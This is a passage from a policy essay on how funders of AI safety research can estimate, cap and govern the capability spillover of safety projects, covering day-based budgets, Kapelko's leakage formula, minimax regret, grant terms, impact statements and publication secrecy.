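There is also evidence of how much progress a measure based on loss misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period must therefore have come from training after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score (range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is not sure that this holds for the closed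 models of the leading companies.

Loss is also no easier than the index to convert into days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on code from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A technique that lowered loss by 0.01 would have equaled about five and a half months of progress at the old rate but only 23 days at the new one.

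Kaplan seems right that loss can't serve as the only limit on a company, and OpenAI did not propose that it should. Larsen and colleagues, who share most of his worries, would still welcome a perplexity limit as a start. For a single safety project, the choice of measure is simpler and depends on whether the project changes pretraining. A team that adds synthetic texts about AI to a model's pretraining data can train small models with and without the texts and compare their losses, which would reveal an effect too small for any benchmark to detect. Human feedback, step grading and training a chatbot to state its confidence all come after pretraining. Measured by perplexity, each would have a spillover of exactly zero, so their teams have to use benchmarks.

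## Setting the number

After measuring a project's capability spillover, a funder still has to decide how much to accept. It can set a limit by adding up the expected days of acceleration from all its projects, by working out when spillover defeats the purpose of safety funding, or by choosing the limit it would least regret. All three methods rely on guesses. Only the first is usable today, and the other two mainly show which facts the limit should depend on.

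### A budget in days

A funder can estimate a project's expected spillover by multiplying three numbers:

expected spillover = gain in days × chance of adoption × share that others would not soon have found

Suppose a safety team invents a training signal that would add one point to the best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about 26 days of progress at the current trend. The funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a leading company will adopt the signal. It also thinks other groups would soon have found three quarters of the gain anyway, which leaves 25% due to the team. The expected spillover is 26 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1.3 days.

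The last factor is the hardest to estimate. "Soon" has to mean before the capabilities that worry the funder arrive, because a gain that others would have matched by then does not make them arrive sooner. The factor is small for an idea that many groups are pursuing and close to 1 for an idea that nobody else is likely to have.

The 1.3 days is an average. If the 25% is the chance that nobody else would have found the technique in time, the project has a 5% chance of bringing capabilities forward by 26 days and a 95% chance of having no effect. A funder with many projects can reasonably plan with averages, but one with a single large project should also consider whether it could accept a 26-day advance. The average is also uncertain. If each of the three numbers behind it could be half or twice the funder's guess, it could be anywhere from 0.16 to 10.4 days.

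### Capping the total

A hundred projects that each add half a day of acceleration add 50 days in total. If the funder wants a total of no more than 10 days and divides it equally, each project may add at most 0.1 days, or about 0.004 index points, which is probably too little for any test to detect.

The funder can instead set a cap on the whole portfolio and examine the few projects likely to produce most of the spillover. Suppose that 90 of the hundred projects have an expected spillover of 0.02 days each, eight have 0.5 days each and two have 10 days each. The total is 25.8 days, and the two largest projects account for more than three quarters of it. If the funder rejects one of them and gets the other's team to cut its spillover to 2 days, the total falls to 7.8 days. That is within the budget, and the other 98 teams don't have to change anything.

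The small projects still need an occasional check. If the funder has underestimated all 90 by a factor of five, they add up to 9 days and use nearly the whole budget. Checking a random sample of about ten would probably reveal an error that large if it affected the whole group. Adding up the estimates can also overstate the total, because two teams that invent the same technique speed up the field only once.

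The 10 days is only an example, and a funder can set its own limit based on how much its projects advance safety. A funder that pays for a tenth of all safety research adds about 36 days of safety progress a year. If a day of capability progress cancels ten days of safety progress, as Christiano guessed, about 3.6 days of spillover a year would cancel all of the funder's contribution, so a limit of 10 days would be far too high. To lose no more than a tenth of the value of its work, the funder would have to keep spillover below 0.36 days a year, or about nine hours.

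A recent attempt to slow AI down gives a sense of how large these amounts are. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. The AI Futures Project's modelling found that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because the company's other research continues during the delay. On this estimate, a spillover budget of 10 days would undo three to five such delays.

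Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A spillover of 10 days is therefore not trivial compared with the delays that companies now impose on purpose. The comparison is rough because Lifland estimates delays to future milestones, and a head start on today's index may shrink before AI reaches them.

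### When leakage defeats the funding

The second method comes from a June 2026 paper by Eduard Kapelko, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. The paper describes a body that arranges for competing AI companies to share compute and data, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. Part of that money ends up advancing capabilities, so the funding affects the date of the leading company's launch as well as the progress of alignment research. It succeeds only if, before that date, researchers learn enough that companies no longer have a reason to race towards a launch whose risks outweigh its value.

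Kapelko derives the share of the money that can leak before success becomes impossible:

critical share = τΓα / (τΓα + L∗κ)

- τ (tau) is the time a company spends on safety research before it launches, here in years.
- Γ (capital gamma) measures how far the leading company is from launching. It is the natural logarithm of the growth still needed in the value of the company's AI, so a Γ of 1.5 means that the value must grow about 4.5-fold.
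- α (alpha) is how much each unit of money spent on safety raises the rate at which researchers learn to make AI safe.
- L∗ is how much of this learning the world needs. It rises with the damage a catastrophe would do, and an L∗ of 3 means that the chance of a safe launch has to reach 95%.
- κ (kappa) is how much each unit of leaked money speeds up the growth of capabilities.

With the invented values τ = 2, Γ = 1.5, α = 1, L∗ = 3 and κ = 1, τΓα and L∗κ both equal 3, so the critical share is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. If leaked money has three times the effect on capabilities, so that κ is 3, L∗κ rises to 9 and the critical share falls to 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25.

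Above the critical share, a larger budget does not get researchers ready before the launch. Suppose κ is 1, 60% of the money leaks, and the leading company would launch in five years if nothing leaked. With one unit of money a year, researchers are ready in 3.75 years, but the leaked money brings the launch forward to 1.7 years. With ten units a year, researchers are ready in 4.5 months, but the launch comes in just under 3 months.

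Below the critical share, some amount of money is enough, but the amount rises steeply with leakage. The table uses the same invented values.

| Leakage | Money needed each year if κ = 1 | Money needed each year if κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 units | 0.30 units |
| 10% | 0.38 units | 0.50 units |
| 20% | 0.50 units | 1.50 units |
| 30% | 0.75 units | No amount is enough |
| 40% | 1.50 units | No amount is enough |
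| 50% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

Kapelko therefore proposes that the body fund only projects whose measured leakage is below a cut-off, set below the critical share to leave a margin. With a critical share of 0.25, for example, the cut-off might be 0.15. The body would publish the measurement for every grant and tighten the cut-off as measurement improved. A new fund should give finding projects with little leakage priority over raising a lot of money, because a rich fund whose leakage is above the critical share does more harm than no fund.

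A single cut-off doesn't account for differences in productivity between projects. In the model, each unit of money given to a project contributes τΓα × (1 − leakage) − L∗κ × leakage. With κ at 1, an ordinary project with 20% leakage contributes 3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2, or 1.8. A project that is three times as productive for safety and has 60% leakage contributes 9 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6, which is also 1.8. The rule would accept the first and reject the second. A funder could avoid this by calculating a separate critical share for the more productive project, which would be 0.75 here, but applicants would then have an incentive to claim that their projects are unusually productive.

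### Why the formula can't supply a figure yet

The rule's most serious problem is how it measures leakage. Kapelko uses the capabilities correlation of Ren and colleagues, which describes a safety test, not where a project's money went. In the earlier example with five invented models, the rule would reject the honesty project, which had no spillover, and accept the attack-resistance project, which had a lot.

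A funder could keep the formula and replace the correlation with a direct estimate of leakage. If a project costs $1 million and advances capabilities as much as $100,000 of ordinary capability research would, its leakage is 10%. Leakage is harder to estimate than a correlation, but it is the quantity that belongs in the formula.

The other parameters have not been measured either. Kapelko lists possible sources for them, such as the market values of AI companies for Γ, surveys of researchers for τ and the past effects of alignment funding for α. For κ, Kapelko cites Ren and colleagues, but they measured test scores, not what a dollar of research adds to capabilities. If the other values stay as above and α ranges from a tenth of κ to ten times κ, the critical share could be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

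The formula also simplifies how safety knowledge builds up by treating the latest rate of learning as though it had always applied. Kapelko also works out a stricter version, in which researchers accumulate knowledge year by year. In that version, multiplying the funding by 100 makes them ready only 10 times sooner, while the leaked money still speeds up capabilities in proportion. At a large enough scale, any leakage makes the launch come before the researchers are ready. With the invented values, a κ of 1 and 10% leakage, the funding succeeds only if it is between about 0.33 and 27 units a year.

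The model probably exaggerates the penalty at very large scale, because it ignores diminishing returns in capability research. A hundred times the money would not speed that research up a hundredfold. But the stricter version also matters at ordinary scale. With the same values, no amount of funding succeeds once leakage is above about 24%, whereas the simple formula allowed leakage of up to 50%.

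Kapelko accepts that some research, including part of interpretability, may have a minimum leakage that nobody knows how to remove. He replies that today's funders don't measure leakage, so even a crude filter would do no worse. This is too optimistic, because a filter that rejected the honesty project and accepted the attack-resistance project would do worse than having no filter.

The formula is more useful for showing which way a limit should move. It implies that a funder can tolerate less leakage as a dangerous launch approaches. With κ at 1, reducing Γ from 1.5 to 0.5 cuts the critical share from 50% to 25%. A limit that was sensible several years before such a launch could therefore be too loose one year before it, even if the projects had not changed.

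### Choosing the limit with the smallest regret

If a funder has no idea how likely its assumptions are to be true, it can choose the limit with the smallest worst-case regret, an approach known as minimax regret. A limit's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best limit the funder could have chosen if it had known the facts.

Suppose a funder is choosing between caps of 2, 10 and 30 days of capability progress. A tighter cap rules out more useful projects, so the three caps would allow 40, 100 and 160 days of safety progress. The funder doesn't know whether a day of capability progress cancels 2 days of safety progress or 10. Each value in the table is the safety progress allowed minus the amount cancelled, assuming the funder uses the whole cap.

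| Cap | Value if a day cancels 2 | Value if a day cancels 10 | Regret in the first case | Regret in the second case | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 36 | 20 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 10 days | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 days | 100 | −140 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The 10-day cap has the smallest worst regret, although it is not the best choice in either case. The method suits a funder that can't put odds on the two cases. If the funder were 95% sure of the first case, the 30-day cap would be worth 88 days on average and the 10-day cap only 76, and ignoring those odds would be a mistake. The result also depends on which cases the funder includes, so somebody who wants a strict limit can get one by adding a frightening case to the table.

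### What a regulator most needs to know

Gan applies minimax regret to a regulator's decision about how to divide an AI company's compute. The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The regulator wants to move more compute into safety research to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but accepts two constraints. In the main case, customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during an 18-month takeoff, and no capability level may arrive more than 12 months late.

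The regulator has to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive than expected, or its results are less useful for stronger models. In three, it also advances capabilities, with each unit of safety compute counting as 0.2 units of capability compute. The AI Futures Project's assumption about the spillover from transparent safety research implies the same ratio.

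The regulator's best fixed choice leaves capability research at 50% and raises safety research from 5% to 14.5%, at the customers' expense. This assumes that once capability research has finished, customers can use all the compute it no longer needs. If there is no spillover, capability research runs as fast as before, so the regulator knows how much service customers will lose. If there is spillover, the effective share of capability research rises from 51% (50 + 0.2 × 5) to 52.9% (50 + 0.2 × 14.5). Customers then get both better models and the freed compute sooner, which makes up for part of their loss. A regulator who knew about the spillover could use this gain to increase safety research further, but one who didn't would have to forgo the increase in case there was no spillover.

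At worst, the uninformed choice leaves the probability of catastrophe 5.90 percentage points higher than an informed regulator could have made it, at about 36% instead of about 30%. This happens when safety research has spillover and also benefits from the growth in compute. Knowing whether spillover exists would reduce this worst-case gap to zero, but knowing whether safety research is weakly productive would leave it at 5.90 points, because that hardly changes which division of compute is best.

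Most of this loss comes from safety research that the regulator could have funded but did not, and little comes from faster capability progress. In the simplest case, the regulator's choice leaves a 58.7% probability of catastrophe with spillover and 58.1% without it. In this model, the main danger of not knowing about spillover is that the regulator will fund too little safety research.

These results come from a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from an AI Futures Project example and assumed how the danger grows. The pattern held when Gan varied the model's other assumptions in 12 ways. In all 12, the regret from spillover was between 7.2 and 10.7 points, and the regret without it never exceeded 1.13. But Gan also assumed that the regulator learns for free, and with certainty, whether spillover exists, and that its size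 is always 0.2 when it does. A real regulator would have to pay for an uncertain estimate of the size, which could be 0.05 or 0.5.

For a regulator who divides compute, the results are still a reason to pay for measurements of spillover before more precise measurements of how productive safety research is. They don't apply to a funder choosing between individual projects, who can pick the productive ones and so needs to know both the spillover and the productivity of each.

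### Adding a safety margin

Whichever method a funder uses, it should add its safety margin once, to the total. If, to be safe, it doubles each of the three factors in a project's expected spillover, the estimate rises eightfold, from 1.3 days to 10.4. That is too cautious, because some guesses will be too low and others too high. If each guess is accurate to within a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is accurate to within a factor of about 3.3. Errors also partly cancel across a hundred projects.

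The margin should cover errors that affect every project, because these do not cancel out. One is a wrong rate for converting index points into days. Another is that the index may not measure what matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The two models in the title lead the index with roughly equal scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2 on these tasks. Two safety projects with equal gains on the index could likewise differ a good deal in how much they speed up real research.

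A funder that could tolerate 10 days might therefore plan for 5. A much larger margin would exclude projects whose benefits exceed their harm.

### Review dates and triggers

The limit should expire after a year unless somebody renews it, a safeguard that the Delaney Clause lacked. One reason is that the pace of AI progress can change within a few years. According to Epoch AI, the best index score among models that did not use long reasoning rose by only 6 points a year. At that rate, one point was worth about 61 days of progress, compared with 26 now. A funder still using the old rate would overstate every gain more than twofold and reject projects that were within the limit. If progress slowed, a funder still using today's rate would understate gains and approve projects that exceeded the limit.

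Some changes should not have to wait for the annual review. Anthropic's training delay has both a date and a condition for extending it. Amodei said that he could prolong it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported. But that wording leaves the company to judge whether it is satisfied. A spillover limit needs conditions that an outsider can check, such as these:

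- The pace of progress changes. Epoch AI publishes a range in which it expects the next record score to fall, which for early December 2026 runs from about 165 to 175. If two records in a row fall outside the range on the same side, the funder should recalculate how many days a point is worth.
- A finished project turns out to have more than three times the spillover that the funder expected. The funder should then re-estimate similar projects.
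- The running total reaches 80% of the cap. The funder should then examine every new project that might use more than a small part of what is left.
- Safety research takes up a much larger share of compute, for instance because regulators raise it from an initial 5% to 25%. Estimates from when it was a small part of the field will then no longer apply.
- AI companies come close to fully automating their research. The funder should then tighten the limit, for the reason that Kapelko's formula gives.
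- The funder has measured the spillover of 50 or more finished projects. It can then set its threshold from their distribution, as the FDA did with 477 carcinogens, instead of from guesses.

The funder should also publish the calculation behind its figure, so that people don't forget where it came from, as US agencies did with their one-in-a-million figure. Anyone reviewing the spillover limit will need to know which guesses it rests on to tell whether new evidence has made them out of date.

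## Applying the limit to grants and publications

A spillover limit has no effect until a funder writes it into the terms of a grant. Suppose a university group asks a foundation for $600,000 over two years to build the code checker, the hypothetical tool described earlier that finds hidden flaws in software written by AI. The foundation is willing to use 1 day of its yearly spillover budget on the project. Somebody has to estimate the spillover, check the estimate, measure the result and decide what to publish. The foundation has the most influence before it signs the grant and almost none after the paper is published.

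### What researchers say about their own work

The group knows the project best, so it should write the first account of the spillover. It would name the parts that could improve a model (here, the trained checker and its labelled examples of flaws), estimate the gain, and list others working on the same thing. The burden of proof starts with the group, but it should only have to give reasons that someone else can check, because few applicants could prove that their work has no spillover.

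Safety researchers have tried statements of this kind. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika published a form called the "x-risk sheet" for researchers to fill in and attach to their papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Two need written answers: how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might hasten capabilities or existential risks. The other four are boxes to tick:

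- General tasks: does the work advance tasks that capability researchers already study?
- General goals: does it help with anything on a long list that includes classification, efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness?
- General aptitude: is the ability one that intelligence or education strongly predicts in people?
- Safety via capabilities: does safety improve along with other capabilities, or because of them?

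The code checker would get a tick for general goals because it classifies software as flawed or sound, but a spam filter would get one too. A tick doesn't show how large the effect is, and the form doesn't call for a measurement, although Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend one elsewhere in the same paper. Their sample answers also show how much the answers depend on who fills in the form. For a paper on anomaly detection, they wrote that the work might improve methods for choosing training examples, but they left the general-goals box empty because there had been little crossover so far. For a mathematical paper on power-seeking, they answered "N/A" to the question about hastening capabilities or risks.

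*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) includes a completed sheet for a technique that could plausibly interest a product team. The paper describes ways to read concepts such as honesty from a model's internal activity and to change the model's behaviour by adjusting that activity. Zou and colleagues wrote in the sheet that the underlying model is fixed and merely "has its behavior nudged", so the work was not improving general capabilities "in any broad way". When asked how the work might hasten danger, they answered that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI.

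The first answer gives a reason that a reader can check but no measurement, although one would not have been hard to add. Zou and colleagues had already used a school science test to choose between versions of a tuned model, and had applied their methods to tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They also reported a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The sheet doesn't cover whether that gain came from honesty or accuracy, which Hendrycks and Mazeika treat very differently. The second answer is plausible, but it is about public attitudes, not what a company could do with the technique.

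Three other sheets vary in candour, and none puts a number on the capability gain. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on training models with feedback from specialists, admits that better reward models may make leading systems more capable, but argues that the paper mainly demonstrates a problem and does not offer a general solution. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of attacks on chatbots, concedes that tools for finding attacks could conceivably improve general capabilities, and that more reliable AI would encourage companies to give it more autonomy. It judges that the safety benefit currently outweighs the possible capability gain. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023), a purely conceptual paper, says it would hasten AI capabilities only as "any comprehensive model of society might".

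The practice had some support at first. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) announced $50,000 in awards for papers that adequately explained their relation to existential risk. Researchers also attached sheets to papers in 2023, including *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). The latest known example is in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of hazardous knowledge published that March. Later examples may exist, but the sheets clearly did not become a normal part of safety papers.

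Sheets like these are useful because a researcher who has made a specific claim in writing can't easily tell a funder one thing and a company another, and a reviewer can challenge the claim. But they are easy to treat as box-ticking, since a long enough chain of reasoning can link almost any paper to safety. A funder who adopted the form would need to add an estimate in days and have somebody outside the project read the answers.

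### Statements about misuse

In 2025, *Misalignment or misuse?* proposed that alignment papers include a short assessment of misuse risks. Such an assessment would complement a spillover statement but could not replace one, because a technique can help a censor without making any model more capable. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that current alignment methods do help censors, and that governments or companies could use them to control what people learn from AI.

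Experience in other research suggests such assessments change behaviour less than one might hope. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, where the potential for misuse is obvious. Only 57% of the papers recognised that potential, and only 15% reported concrete countermeasures. Of the 31 papers that recognised it, 48% reported no countermeasure of any kind.

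Some forms also make it easy to dismiss the question. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) answers "N/A" to a checklist question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, with the explanation that "The paper poses no such risks." This may well be correct for a paper about a method, but a reader can't tell how carefully anyone considered the risks. A funder should ask for the most plausible harmful use even when the applicant thinks it unlikely.

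### What funders ask for now

The clearest spillover criteria, quoted earlier, are from the US National Science Foundation and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Both exclude work whose main effect is on capabilities. Most funders' published criteria do not mention spillover.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists five criteria for AISI's 2025 fund. A proposal must be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team must be likely to deliver. None of these criteria covers spillover. The fund also offers successful applicants private investment to speed up "commercial alignment solutions". A funder who counts commercial effects as spillover would have to treat this as a drawback. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and a similar programme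 was unlikely in 2026.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, included no spillover criterion in the overview of its 2025 technical call. Its separate call for better tests of AI capabilities required new benchmarks to meet five criteria: relevance to catastrophic risk, a focus on agents, validity, difficulty and good scientific practice. Spillover isn't among them, although a developer would want to train on a difficult and realistic test for agents. Coefficient Giving's list of ineligible subjects for AI governance grants also omits spillover, but this matters less because governance research seldom produces anything that improves a model.

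According to *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation tries to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon without its support, and is unlikely to fund research that aims at commercially valuable results. The second preference should indirectly reduce spillover, because companies are less likely to adopt a result with little commercial value. The first could increase it, because any capability gain from a project that nobody else would have done is entirely due to the funder.

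The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, supports outside researchers mainly with free computing power. Its own researchers helped keep the x-risk sheets in use, but like the other funders, it has no known numerical limit on capability gains.

A spillover statement would fit easily into existing procedures. Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest, then requested more detail only from the promising ones. Asking for the statement at the second stage would spare the other applicants from writing one.

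### Independent screening

Once the group has given its reasons, the foundation should have to find fault with them. It needs a reviewer who understands the research and gains nothing from the project. AISI's process is a useful model. Each shortlisted applicant spends four weeks improving the proposal with an expert called a research sponsor, and then a panel independent of the sponsors assesses it. A sponsor who has helped design a project is likely to want it funded, and so is a poor judge of its spillover.

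The hardest conflicts of interest involve AI companies. AISI lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the fund's backers, and the application guidance allows each backer to score proposals by its own criteria. A company's engineers would know best whether the code checker could improve their next model. But they might also want that improvement, and reading the proposal could give them the idea of using the checker that way. The foundation could ask them general questions, such as whether they already train on labelled software flaws, without showing them the proposal or giving them a vote.

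Reviewers will also make mistakes. Suppose that 5 of 100 proposals would exceed the limit, and that the reviewers flag 4 of those 5 but also 10 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 14 flagged proposals would exceed the limit, so the foundation would lose 10 acceptable projects if it rejected them all. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look or a measurement. The foundation should also have a second reviewer read a few of the unflagged proposals, since nobody would otherwise learn about the one the first reviewers missed.

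### How biology classified its risky projects

US biologists have more experience with this problem, because some research on dangerous germs could help cause a pandemic. From 2017, a federal framework required special review of projects "reasonably anticipated" to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects went through this review in the first five years. Congress's audit office complained in 2023 that the government had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant.

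In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy with two categories. The first covered experiments on listed germs and toxins if the work might produce one of nine outcomes, such as easier transmission. The second covered experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The researcher first decided whether a project belonged in either category, a committee at the institution checked that judgment, and the funding agency made the final decision.

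The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have "significant societal consequences" and sought or achieved one of seven outcomes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked grant holders to identify affected projects and suspended dozens of them that summer, including some on tuberculosis. The September 2025 deadline passed without a new policy.

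The 2017 framework seems to have caught too little, and the 2025 definition was so broad that researchers were unsure whether it covered routine work. Both depended on wording that honest people could interpret differently. The 2024 policy was better designed because researchers could look up a germ on a list and other people checked their answer. But the order to revise or replace it came the day before it was due to take effect, so there is little evidence of how well it would have worked.

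AI research has no equivalent of a list of germs, and "may advance general capabilities" is at least as vague as "reasonably anticipated". A funder can do better by listing outputs that would require a full review if a project planned to release them, such as a grader usable on ordinary tasks, more than 1,000 expert-checked answers, or an environment in which a model can be trained. The applicant would then answer factual questions instead of judging whether the work is dangerous. The funder would have to update the list every year, because researchers would soon be making things it didn't mention.

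### Measurements and milestones

Before the first payment, the foundation and the group should agree on the tests, the control model, the model sizes to train and the result that would trigger a review. The foundation should add the cost of these tests to the grant.

The foundation estimated about 1 day by assuming that the code checker's gain would halve with every tenfold increase in compute, from 0.4 index points in a small model to 0.2 in a larger one. Suppose that after a year the gain in the larger model is found to be 0.3 points. The same method then gives about 0.17 points for the strongest models, which is 4.4 days of progress, or 3.3 days after allowing for a 75% chance of adoption. The project would use more than three times its share of the budget.

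The grant agreement should state in advance what happens if the measured gain exceeds the limit. The group might stop using the checker to train models but continue to develop it as an inspection tool, while the foundation takes up to 30 days to decide. The burden of proof then shifts to the group, which has to show why the training work should resume. If the foundation misses its deadline, the work should resume, so that a slow reviewer can't end a project by doing nothing. The agreement should also fix the number of repeat measurements, since a group that can keep repeating a noisy test will eventually get a low result.

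AISI's payment terms would make such a condition enforceable. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the project reports on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A funder on those terms can withhold the next payment rather than recover money already spent. But a small organisation with no savings may struggle to pay its staff while it waits.

A case from biology shows why the details of the measurement matter. In 2016 NIH let the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, continue a project on hybrid bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan. EcoHealth had to stop and report if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to immediately report a relevant result from mice. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report, and that it had measured the virus's genetic material,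 not the amount of live virus. The condition included a number, but the two sides still disagreed about which measurement it applied to and whether EcoHealth had properly reported the result.

### Deciding what to publish

By the time the paper is ready, the group has measured the spillover. The foundation can then agree to full publication, ask for a delay, ask the group to leave something out, or ask it to publish nothing. If the measured spillover is within the agreed limit, whoever wants to hold something back should have to justify it. If it is over the limit, the group should have to explain why publication is still worthwhile.

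The table shows the net value of each option in days of safety progress, first if a day of capability progress cancels 10 days of safety progress and then if it cancels 40. All the gains are invented, and those for full publication come from the earlier example.

| Decision | Safety gain | Capability gain | Value if a day cancels 10 | Value if a day cancels 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 30 days | 1 day | 20 days | −10 days |
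| Delay by six months | 15 days | 0.5 days | 10 days | −5 days |
| Publish the findings but not the trained checker | 25 days | 0.3 days | 22 days | 13 days |
| Publish nothing | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |

The row for a delay assumes that another group would have published the same idea in a year. Waiting six months then halves the head start that capability researchers get, but it also halves the benefit to safety researchers. A delay is therefore never the best choice in this example unless somebody uses the time. For example, the group could give the checker privately to safety teams and auditors, who would get most of the benefit six months before everyone else.

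Partial publication does best in both columns because the trained checker causes most of the spillover. That holds only if the checker is hard to rebuild from the paper. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. Six months later two recent graduates released a replica they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original that November. Withholding the model gained some months for studying misuse but would not have worked for much longer.

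Many universities refuse on principle to accept grants that let the funder veto publication. In the United States, research subject to such a veto may also lose the exemption from export controls that covers openly published basic research. A foundation that expects to need a veto should support a group outside a university, or ask the researchers to separate the risky part before they start.

### Research groups that chose secrecy

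In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Nate Soares, then its director, explained that some of the ideas might help people build more capable AI. He also wanted the researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they would be safe to publish. The policy reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring someone to show a benefit from releasing a result before it was released.

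At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the main research covered by its secrecy policy had made too little progress and that MIRI was moving away from it. By 2024 it had made public communication and policy work its priorities. The secrecy may have prevented some spillover, but outsiders can't tell because they don't know what MIRI found. They also can't tell whether outside criticism would have shown sooner that the research was failing.

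Conjecture published a more detailed policy in July 2022. It sorted information into three levels: secret, which only named people could know; private, which a defined group could share; and public. The company still published some interpretability research under this policy. In early 2023 Conjecture turned to a different research plan. There is no good public evidence of how much spillover the policy prevented.

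The question became more pressing for interpretability researchers in spring 2023, because designers of new models had begun to draw on the discovery of induction heads. Soares wrote that he still supported interpretability research, but that researchers should keep it private if they came to understand AI well enough to advance the most capable systems. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan thought there was no general answer. They proposed that researchers widely publish work with little potential to advance capabilities, and first show work with more potential to a few trusted people and organisations.

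Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal seems the more practical, since most interpretability papers don't help anyone design a model. But it requires researchers to guess a paper's potential before others have read it. They would probably have seen little potential in the paper describing induction heads, for example. The members of a small circle of trusted readers also tend to know each other already, which leaves out newcomers and researchers in other countries.

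### What secrecy costs

The most obvious drawback of withholding results is duplicated work. If three groups each spend a year on a result that a fourth has already found but kept private, safety research loses three years of work. Capability researchers who would have used the result also lose time, but there are far more of them, so they are more likely to rediscover it.

Secrecy also means that fewer people look for mistakes. When OpenAI published its work on grading each step of a model's reasoning, other researchers could test the method on later models, and some found that it no longer helped much. If OpenAI had kept the method private, safety researchers elsewhere might have continued to overestimate it. Mistakes in safety research are especially harmful when a company relies on a faulty safeguard to justify releasing a model.

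Researchers who can't publish have trouble showing future employers what they have done, which makes it harder to recruit people to the field. Some proposals would instead require AI companies to publish their safety research, partly so that outsiders can see whether it really is safety research.

The drawbacks of withholding research justify publishing by default, with exceptions for specific items such as a trained grader, a set of answers or a training environment. Withholding a whole line of research makes sense only if the expected capability gains are large, others are unlikely to find the same result soon, and the group can use the result for safety without telling many people. Few academic projects meet all three conditions.

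### Audits and sanctions

The foundation should review its estimate of the project's capability gains about two years after the project ends. By then it may be able to see whether product teams have adopted the checker and whether another group has published the same idea. Auditing a random sample of 10 out of 60 projects would be enough to show whether the foundation's estimates are systematically too low, and it could publish the original estimates beside the later ones. The group's staff may have left by the time of the review, so the foundation should collect the raw test results with the final report and withhold the last 5% of the grant, or $30,000, until it has them.

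If the foundation suspects that the group hid a gain, the foundation should have to prove it. It can then stop payments, recover money if the agreement allows it, tell the university and refuse future applications. Financial penalties alone are probably too weak. Suppose the foundation audits one project in five and detects half of the concealed gains in those projects, so that a group hiding a gain has a 10% chance of being caught. If an honest report would cost the group its second year of funding, worth $300,000, the fine would have to exceed $3 million to outweigh the expected benefit of concealment, and no university would sign such an agreement. Having an outside tester run the measurements would work better than any fine, because the group would have much less opportunity to hide the result.

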